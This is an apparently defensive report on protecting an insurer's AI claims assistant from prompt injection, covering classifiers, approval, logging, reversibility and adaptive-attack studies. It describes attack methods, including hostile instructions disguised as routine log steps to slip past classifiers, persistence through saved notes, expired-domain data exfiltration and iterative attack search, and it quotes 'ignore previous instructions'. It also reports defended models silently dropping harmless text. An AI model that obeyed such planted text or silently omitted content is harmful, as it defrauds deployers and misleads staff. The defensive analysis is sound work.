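A classifier for prompt injection is a program, often a small AI model, that scores each piece of content on how likely it is to contain a hostile instruction. The deployer chooses a threshold, and the software blocks or holds anything that scores above it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is one commercial example.

Many organisations send all their AI traffic through a gateway, a single service that sits between their applications and the models they rent. A classifier there covers every application, including ones that other departments built without telling the security team much. But the classifier may have no information about what each application is for, so it may misclassify a sentence such as "transfer the balance to this account", which is normal in a payment request but suspicious in a photograph of a car door.

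Most such classifiers read text, so the gateway has to run OCR on scans and photographs and transcribe recordings. If the application uses a different OCR program, the classifier may miss words that reach the model. If the model processes the image or audio directly, the extracted text only approximates what the model receives. The insurer should ask suppliers for results on scans and recordings, because a high score on typed emails doesn't show that extraction and classification work together.

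### Forty-four false alarms for each real one

Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer handles 200,000 claim files a year and 50 of them contain a hostile instruction. Suppose also that a classifier detects 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files.

| Files | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 199,950 | About 2,000 |

Only 45 of about 2,045 alarms, or roughly 2%, are real. Harmless files outnumber hostile ones by about 4,000 to one, so even a classifier with a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

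If an employee needs five minutes for each alarm, half the time assumed in the earlier example, the insurer spends about 170 hours a year on review. At £25 an hour, this costs £4,300, which an insurer of this size can afford. Rejecting flagged claims automatically would save that money, but about 98% of the rejected claimants would have done nothing wrong.

Boredom is a bigger problem than the hours spent reviewing files. An employee who has cleared 44 harmless files in a row may not look closely at the next one. The alarm should therefore show the passage that triggered it and the converted image the passage came from.

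Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 200 false alarms, and 18% of all alarms would then be real. When attacks are rare, this helps the reviewer far more than raising detection from 90% to 99%, which would add four or five true alarms a year.

### The harmless text that defended models drop

A false alarm is at least visible, but a defended model can also omit suspicious text from its work without telling anyone, and the usual tests count this as a success.

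*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a model discards inserted text instead of treating it as part of the document. In one example, the model has to list every university named in a document, and someone has inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California". One that treats the question as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, as the task requires, while one that discards it leaves Stanford out. An ordinary attack test would score the last two the same.

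They ran 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting on 48 combinations of model, settings and defence, using static attacks. Security was the share of cases in which the model did not carry out the inserted instruction, and fidelity was the share in which it did not leave that instruction out when doing the task. No combination scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, had the best fidelity at 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. SecAlign, the training method that *The Framing Gap* also tested, raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

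The results for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, show how much four defences differ. ASIDE and ISE change how the model represents untrusted text, and DefensiveTokens adds specially trained tokens to the prompt.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Obeyed the inserted text | Dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 7.7% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% |

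Hermon and colleagues tested these defences on three open models. The defended versions dropped between 20% and 57% of the inserted sentences, compared with 4% to 19% for the undefended versions. Commercial models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 Mini for security (85.2% against 61.6%) but lower for fidelity (67.7% against 89.9%).

These percentages show what could happen to sentences in a claim file that resemble orders. A claimant may write "do not send letters to my old address" or "pay the garage directly", and a summary that left out the first of these could lead an employee to post medical details to the wrong house. A defended assistant would not necessarily lose a quarter of an ordinary claim file, because every inserted sentence was meant to look like an instruction, and some carried phrases typical of attacks.

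The insurer can easily check for this by adding 200 harmless requests of this kind to old claim files and counting how many appear in the summaries. It could repeat the test whenever it changes a model or a defence.

### Tuning the defences

Supporters of screening can reply that the insurer doesn't have to accept a supplier's default settings. Hermon and colleagues offer a formula for choosing when to filter a suspicious passage. Let α be the chance that it is hostile, C_sec the cost of letting a hostile passage through, and C_fid the cost of dropping a harmless one. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α × C_sec, and dropping it costs (1 − α) × C_fid. Dropping is cheaper when:

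α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

For the claims assistant, assume that a hostile file costs £1,000 on average and an employee's check costs £2. The threshold is then about 0.2%, so alarms are worth checking even if only 2% of them are real. For a tool that translates letters and has no other access, assume that a hijack costs £20 and a missing sentence costs £80. The threshold is then 80%, so the tool should keep nearly everything. A gateway that applied the same threshold to both applications would be badly set for at least one of them, which weakens the claim that a single product can cover the whole organisation.

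Holding a file for an employee to review is also much less damaging than silently deleting part of it, so a classifier that flags whole files avoids some of the harm that Hermon and colleagues found inside models.

Developers can also retrain the models. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer keeping an inserted sentence as text over dropping it, and dropping it over obeying it. On editing tasks not used in this training, the model dropped 16.8% of inserted sentences, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed fewer than 1%. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one small model and fixed attacks.

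OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses no more harmless requests than before, but this is a weaker reply because a model can accept a request and still leave out a sentence. More reasoning may help somewhat. In the models Hermon and colleagues compared, the highest level of reasoning raised security by 12.6 points on average and lowered fidelity by only 0.9.

### What layers add

Supporters of this view can combine methods. Anthropic's prompt injection probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool requests. In the browsing test, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if attacks could succeed in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 could plausibly find none.

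This impressive result doesn't show what screening incoming content can do alone, because auto mode partly works by stopping actions. The tests with only the probes are more informative. In those tests, the probes cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 70% to 76% in coding, but by only 28% to 40% when the model operated a screen. A company that builds its own assistant on a rented model should also check whether it gets these safeguards, because Anthropic offers auto mode only in some products.

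These percentages can be compared with what the insurer would need. The costing of access limits assumed 20 successful attacks a year, each causing a loss of £32,000, or £4,300 with least privilege. Suppose screening costs £24,000 a year, with £20,000 for a subscription and about £4,000 for review.

| Defences | Yearly cost | Expected annual loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege only | £20,000 | £86,000 | £106,000 |
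| Screening only, stopping 90% of successful attacks | £24,000 | £64,000 | £88,000 |
| Least privilege, closed outbound channels and isolated reader | £50,000 | £22,000 | £72,000 |
| Least privilege and screening that stops 90% | £44,000 | £8,600 | £52,600 |
| Least privilege and screening that stops 50% | £44,000 | £43,000 | £87,000 |

On these assumptions, screening is the better defence to build first if it stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If it stops less than about 87%, least privilege is the better first choice. As the second defence, screening beats closing the outbound channels and isolating the reader if it stops more than about two-thirds of them.

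Anthropic's probes scored below 87% in both tests of Opus 4.8 and above two-thirds only in the coding test. The attackers in those tests had refined their methods, so screening might do better against a claimant who copies a trick from a website. An insurer that expects mostly copied tricks could reasonably buy screening early, but it should test the classifier on its own files before assuming it will reach 90%.

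If switching to a more resistant model cut successful attacks from 20 a year to five, least privilege would still save £138,500 at a cost of £20,000. Adding screening after that would save only about £19,000, which is less than it costs.

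## The view that human approval, monitoring and recovery come first

Even if screening stopped 90% of the insurer's assumed 20 successful attacks a year, two would still get through. Some security specialists would therefore spend money early on detecting such attacks, stopping them before they do harm, and undoing any harm they do. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-authors advises defenders to assume that attackers will get in and to stop them at a later step.

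Monitoring can also reveal that another defence has stopped working. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce had limited where the product could send data, and the limit was probably sound when it was set. But Agentforce still trusted web domains whose registration had expired, so an attacker could buy one for $5 and send customer data to it.

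### The seven steps of the promptware kill chain

A kill chain divides an attack into steps so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection as the first step, initial access, of a kind of malware they call promptware. In this step, the planted text enters the model's prompt. The table applies their other six steps to the claims assistant.

| Step | What it could look like at the insurer | Control that could break it |
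|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation: getting the model to do what it would normally refuse | A line in an estimate convinces the model that head office has waived the payment rules | Separate software holds the payment for an employee, whatever the model has concluded |
| Reconnaissance: finding out what the system can reach | The model tries tools that this claim doesn't need | Refused calls trigger an alert and pause the assistant |
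| Persistence: surviving beyond one session | The assistant copies the instruction into its notes and reads it again next week | An employee checks free text before it enters the notes |
| Command and control: sending new orders to a hijacked system | A saved note makes the assistant check a web page for instructions | Staff delete the note, and software reports any request to an unfamiliar address |
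| Lateral movement: spreading to other systems or users | The assistant repeats the instruction in an email that a garage's own AI system reads | Software holds outgoing messages that repeat text from an upload |
| Actions on objective: doing the harm | A false payment or a leak of records | An employee approves the action, or staff cancel it during a delay |

Keeping planted text out of the notes would prevent persistence and also command and control, which needs both persistence and a way to fetch untrusted content from the internet. However, a claimant who can keep adding documents to a claim has a slower way to send new orders, so the insurer should also watch for unusual series of uploads.

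Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. By their count, 22 covered four or five attack steps and the rest covered fewer. Twelve of the 21 most recent cases included persistence, but only two of the 36 achieved command and control through prompts alone. They chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the numbers are better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they usually do.

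An attacker can also skip steps when the planted instruction is for something the model would do anyway. Initial access may then be enough. Approving a £290 repair is part of the assistant's normal job, so a hidden line that inflates a £90 estimate needs no escalation, reconnaissance or persistence. An insurer that can build only one or two of these controls should therefore start with those at the bottom of the table, where money or data leaves the system.

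### Which actions need approval, and from whom

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest requiring it where an error would do serious harm, such as when deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. For the insurer, these actions might include payments above £300, first payments to a new bank account, changes of bank details and emails with attachments.

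Suppose such actions arise in 3% of the 200,000 claim files and each takes an employee three minutes. The insurer then spends 300 hours a year on 6,000 approvals, which costs £7,500 at £25 an hour. Approving something in every file would take 10,000 hours and cost £250,000. (These and the other costings in this section are illustrative.)

For large payments, the approver should be someone other than the employee who asked the assistant to settle the claim. This makes it harder for a dishonest employee to use the assistant as cover, and it brings in someone who hasn't been reading the assistant's summaries. If 600 of the 6,000 approvals need a second person, the extra work takes 30 hours and costs £750.

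### What the approver should see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal. The approver can spot the problem only by tracing what went into the file and comparing it with the user's original restriction.

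They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged six harmless requests and six malicious ones.

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
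| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising it is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two screens could plausibly have been zero. Reorganising didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The volunteers were also unpaid and saw far more malicious requests than an insurer's staff would.

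The study still supports a few inexpensive design choices. The insurer's approval screen should show the amount, account and recipient taken directly from the pending payment, because a hijacked model can write a reassuring summary. For example, it could describe a £4,800 payment to an account added yesterday as "Settle the repair claim". The screen should also show the rule that applies and link to the original photograph and estimate. If any detail changes after approval, the software should ask for approval again.

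### How often people approve without looking

The best data on human approval comes from programmers who use coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they examine some kinds of request more closely than others.

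Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee handling real money. Anthropic also benefits from showing that its automated alternative is better. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, supports the same conclusion. It found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make the action's effects clear.

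These rates affect whether approval is worth its cost. Suppose ten of the insurer's 6,000 approval requests a year result from planted instructions, and each would cost £5,000 if approved. Approval then has to stop 15% of them to recover its £7,500 cost.

| Share stopped | Where the rate comes from | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | £2,500 | −£5,000 |
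| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | £6,800 | −£700 |
| 45.0% | Hossain and colleagues' short description | £22,500 | £15,000 |
| 75.8% | Their screen organised around the consequence | £37,900 | £30,400 |

The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they show how quickly human approval loses its value when people stop paying attention. Even the best screen would also delay honest claimants. If staff using it wrongly held 14% of harmless requests, as the volunteers did, about 850 honest claimants would wait, and clearing their cases at ten minutes each would cost another £3,500.

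The insurer's 6,000 approvals come to 24 per working day, or 12 each for two employees. That is far fewer than the 50 at which the testers' performance collapsed, but only about one request a month would be hostile. To check that staff are still looking, the insurer could add two fake hostile requests a week and count how many they catch.

### What designers have changed

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative in March and announced in October that it would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

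Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without review. A classifier checks actions that could do more damage. It uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

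In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed, so having a person review every request as well would have added very little. In a much smaller test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

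For the insurer, this suggests letting software make the rule-based decisions and leaving the few that need judgement to people. Hossain and colleagues tested software that traced where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's restriction or lacked enough evidence. With one small open model, the software reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 in 120. An insurer could send the unclear cases to an employee instead of blocking them.

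### What to log

David C advises deployers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input, output and tool use. A multimodal system needs to keep the images, audio and documents the model received as well as a transcript, because staff investigating a claim have to see or hear them.

| What to keep | What it lets staff do |
|---|---|
| The original photograph, scan or recording, and its converted version | Find text that appeared only after resizing or transcription |
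| The full prompt and the model's output | See whether the output followed the claimant's text |
| Every tool call, with its exact details and result | List what the assistant did and what needs reversing |
| Failed and refused calls | Notice an attack before it works |
| Approvals, with the name, time and screen shown | Find out whether the approver could have spotted the problem |
| Changes to the assistant's access | Find out when a limit stopped applying |

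Storage is cheap, since a year's files take up four terabytes at an assumed 20 megabytes per claim file. Privacy is the harder problem, because the logs will contain bank details and medical reports that are worth stealing. The insurer should restrict who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs. They also concede that the logs may be huge and repetitive, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. An alert therefore needs to trigger an automatic response, such as pausing the claim, because staff may not read it until after the payment has gone.

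Monitoring also catches less when logs are incomplete. The software that Hossain and colleagues tested detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 51 of 80 when it received incomplete records.

### Failed calls as an early warning

David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so responding to failed tool calls could catch them earlier. At the insurer, a failed call might be an attempt to pay the same claim twice, pay more than the cap or use a tool the assistant doesn't have.

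Suppose an attacker needs ten attempts to find one that works, and each failure has a 30% chance of producing a refused call. If the attempts are independent, the insurer has a 96% chance of receiving at least one warning from the nine failures before the attack works. To use that warning, the insurer has to connect attempts made through different claims or accounts, perhaps by comparing uploaded images, devices and bank details.

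The model's harmless mistakes also cause failed calls, so the insurer should measure the normal rate for a month before setting an alert. Unlike a classifier's alarm, a refused payment is a definite event that staff can investigate without judging whether some wording looks hostile.

This warning has two large gaps. An attacker may practise on the same rented model elsewhere and use only the finished attack on the insurer. And an inflated estimate produces a valid payment request, so there is no failure to detect.

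### What makes an action reversible

*Task-State Governance* (2026) divides an agent's actions into those that are reversible, those that a further action can partly make up for, and those that are irreversible. It classes a completed financial settlement as irreversible and warns against offering an "undo" button when some effects would remain.

| The assistant's action | Can the insurer undo it? | What to prepare |
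|---|---|---|
| Moves a file to another queue | Yes | A record of the previous queue |
| Approves a payment that has not left | Yes | A delay and a cancel button |
| Sends a misleading email | Partly, with a correction | A correction that staff can send quickly |
| Pays a fraudster | Only if someone returns the money | A contact at the bank and a tested recovery process |
| Sends out a medical report | No | Approval or an access limit beforehand |

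Delaying a payment can keep it reversible for longer. Suppose a fraudster gets five false payments of £290 through each day. The insurer loses £43,500 if staff notice the fraud after 30 days and £2,900 if they notice after two. If it holds each payment for two days and staff notice within that time, it loses nothing. Honest claimants wait too, so the insurer might delay only first payments to new accounts.

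Staff also need to know in advance how to reverse each action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard description for each tool that lists which action reverses its effects, who may reverse them, what reversal costs and how long it remains possible. The tool descriptions in MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software, do not directly include these details. *POLAR* (2026) describes two research systems that plan for reversal. SagaLLM prepares reversing actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that another agent can undo them.

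An insurer probably can't buy much of this ready-made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to reverse bad decisions or their effects in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were even rarer. It also notes that the system must save the information needed to reverse an action when it takes that action, so adding this after an attack would be too late.

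The insurer can rehearse an incident in roughly this order:

1. Pause the assistant and cancel its access to other systems.
2. Hold all payments and emails that have not left.
3. Copy the logs to a place the assistant can't reach.
4. Remove the planted text from the assistant's notes and search other claims for the same material.
5. Reverse the assistant's actions, starting with the latest, and contact anyone affected.
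6. Restart it with fewer tasks until staff have found and fixed the cause.

Removing the planted text has to come before the restart, because otherwise the assistant could read it again and repeat the attack.

### Where detection comes too late

Data theft was the most common goal in the cases that Brodt and colleagues analysed, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical report once a recipient has read it. A canary token, a piece of fake data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, is one way to detect theft. The insurer could add an imaginary customer to its database and raise an alarm whenever the assistant opened that record, but the assistant might already have opened thousands of real records by then.

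In the earlier costing, each of the 20 successful attacks a year cost £32,000 without access limits, including £25,000 from leaked records. Suppose approval, monitoring and recovery together cost £30,000 a year, and cut losses from false payments by three-quarters and losses from misleading summaries and fraudulent emails by half. Suppose also that they cut losses from leaks by only 10%, mainly by preventing repeats.

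The loss per attack then falls to £25,000, which saves £140,000 a year. Least privilege saved £554,000 for £20,000, so it is a much better first purchase for an assistant that can search the customer database. With least privilege already in place, each attack costs £4,300. If the package halves that loss, it saves £43,000 a year, which is still more than it costs.

The order could be different for an assistant that can't reach other customers' records and whose payments are held for two days. The insurer could recover from most of its mistakes, so monitoring might reasonably come before an expensive redesign. Even where access limits come first, basic logs and a way to stop the assistant should be ready on the first day. They cost little, and the logs help the insurer replace its guess of 20 attacks a year with evidence.

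Approval can prevent a leak because an employee sees the message before it leaves, but it covers only the routes that pass through an approver. EchoLeak sent data through an image that the employee's software loaded automatically, so no approval screen would have appeared. The insurer needs to close such automatic routes and can then use approval for the emails and attachments it still has to send.

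## Do defences hold against attackers who adapt, and how common are such attackers?

The insurer's cost estimates so far have relied on guesses that screening stops between 50% and 90% of attacks and that 20 attacks a year would succeed without it. The first guess may be far too high if claimants revise their attacks until one works, and the second is too high if hardly any claimants attempt an attack. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly how adaptation affects defences, but there is much less evidence on how often deployers face attackers of any kind.

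### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

In the best-known test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. The other ten address prompt injection.

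| Type | Defences | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark the untrusted text, repeat the user's request after it, or add protective wording to the prompt |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to detect attacks |
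| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check to see whether the content has changed what the model does |

The main automated attacker was a language model that wrote a hostile instruction, received the defended system's response and a score from a second model, and used its earlier attempts to write better ones. It had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL. For some defences, the team instead trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks.

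The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded, first with AgentDojo's standard static attack and then with the adaptive one.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
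| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, rose from 5% to 96%. The other four defences also failed against attackers trained with reinforcement learning.

Under adaptive attacks, some of the seven products helped GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting, for example, cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger attack budget would raise the lower figures. The static results alone would suggest that this model needed no defence and that all seven products were perfect. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard was the most resistant, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%.

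The classifiers failed largely because many of the successful texts didn't look hostile. These texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step, such as making a log entry, that had to come before the user's task. Claim files are full of similar sentences, so a classifier strict enough to catch these attacks would also flag many honest claims.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, for example, 0.2% to 0.3% worked.

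### What the study did not test

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or other designs that set the plan before reading untrusted content, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the paper's 14 authors helped create CaMeL, so an independent team should test it too.

They also didn't measure how much harm access limits, payment caps or human approval would have prevented after an attack succeeded. All the attacks were text, so a defence that converts images or audio needs its own adaptive test.

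The attackers also had better conditions than most insurance claimants would. The team deliberately gave them plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a classifier, they saw its confidence score after each attempt. A claimant may wait days and learn only whether the claim succeeded. The study therefore shows that these defences can fail, but not what share of real attacks on the insurer they would stop.

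### Later tests on newer models

Other researchers have found the same pattern, though the size of the effect varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. *PIArena* (2026) found that an attack that changed its strategy did much better than static ones against nearly every defence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the 12 defences on two small open models and found a smaller gap. When attackers adapted, the average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one model and by 11.5 percentage points on the other.

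*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check on the model's answers in the application's own code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This supports containment, but the case was an easy one because software can search an answer for a known secret. A misleading omission in a claim summary can't be found that way.

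It is less clear whether limits on actions would hold up as well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) described this as unknown for designs such as CaMeL when a strong attacker knows the policy.

The best evidence that models themselves have improved comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from a public contest now work less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model use one harmless tool unrelated to its task.

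| Model under attack | Scenarios broken by Gemini 3.8 Flash in 150 attempts | Scenarios broken by Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts | Scenarios broken by Gemini 4 Argon in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared to resist every attack until it faced an attacker as capable as itself. A model's resistance will therefore tend to decline as attackers get access to better models, even if the model doesn't change. The results for the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are a warning to deployers planning to run an open model on their own machines without other defences.

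These rates may overstate the danger to a finished product. The Gemini models ran without Google's additional safeguards, and a model that would use a harmless tool might still refuse to make a suspicious payment. In a smaller test with safeguards on, a weaker attacker limited to 25 attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Fifty attempts at a defended system

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

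1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A defence that halves the success rate from 10% to 5% lowers an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts only from 99.5% to 92.3%. The attacker needs 14 attempts instead of seven for a better-than-even chance. The same arithmetic applies when many people attack, as in the contest. At a success rate of 0.2%, 500 submissions would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

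The same halving helps much more against 50 fraudsters who try once each, because the insurer can then expect 2.5 successes instead of five. The expected-loss formula fully reflects that reduction. But the formula overstates the benefit if one success gives the attacker everything, such as the whole customer database, or if the attacker can repeat whatever worked.

The table can understate attackers' chances because attackers learn from each attempt. Kurakin and colleagues tested their strongest attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting it with no recorded strategies. The attacker succeeded in 65% of the scenarios when it kept no record of what worked, and in 95% when it saved each successful method and tried it on later scenarios. Criminals who share or sell methods could improve in the same way.

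Differences between targets can lower an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose half of the insurer's claim types let an attack through 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is still 10%, but a fraudster who picks one type at random and makes 50 attempts on that type has only about a 50% chance of success. Nasr and colleagues' software usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts, which suggests that some targets were much harder than others.

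### What a limit on attempts changes

Capping the number of attempts can help more than a modest improvement in the model. If a fraudster gets only three attempts, a defence that halves the success rate of each one from 10% to 5% still nearly halves the chance that any succeeds, from 27.1% to 14.3%. In every combination of model and defence for which Nasr and colleagues give the number of attempts, at least half of the successful searches took 13 or more, so a limit of ten would have stopped them.

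The insurer could let the assistant process five submissions for each claim and send any further ones to an employee. It should count submissions rather than files, because an honest claimant with storm damage may upload 30 photographs at once. The count also has to cover linked accounts, because a fraudster with ten accounts and five submissions on each would still have 50 attempts.

Giving attackers less feedback also slows them. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 27% of scenarios without seeing the target's reasoning and in 39% when it could read that reasoning. The insurer can hide the model's reasoning and classifier scores from a claimant and still tell them that an employee is checking the file.

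None of these limits stops a fraudster from practising elsewhere.

### What searches of the public web have found

The most systematic evidence on real attackers comes from web pages, because anyone can search them. In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Google searched for phrases common in prompt injections, used its Gemini model to classify each match as a real attempt or an article about the subject, and had people check the results.

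The prompt injections Google found on web pages included pranks, attempts by website owners to shape AI summaries, promotion by businesses, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude, and Google saw few signs of the advanced methods that researchers had published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the rise may be from a very low base.

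In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the same archive and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. The sites' own operators placed 81% of these instructions. When the team added results from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

They also tested the instructions in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models reading plain text followed them most often, up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

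Both searches probably make attackers look cruder than they are. The searches relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would miss an instruction written as a routine office note, the style that got past the classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' tests. They also couldn't cover emails, private documents or files uploaded to an insurer.

If claim files contained planted instructions as often as these web pages do, one or two of the insurer's 200,000 files a year would contain them. The earlier estimate of screening costs assumed 50. The web figure is a poor substitute for that guess, because claimants can get paid by fooling the assistant, an incentive most website owners don't have.

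### Attempts at fraud and theft

Some of the planted instructions are clearly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples found by the security firm Forcepoint, including one that gave an agent full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought templates shared between sites were a sign of organised tools.

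In July, the security firm Zscaler found websites that told AI agents to pay a fee of a few dollars in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four of 26 models made the payment in Zscaler's tests. The attacker's account had received some money, but not in the amount the site requested, so it is unclear whether any agent outside the tests was fooled. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee small to stay within agents' spending limits. A fraudster could likewise stay under the insurer's £300 cap.

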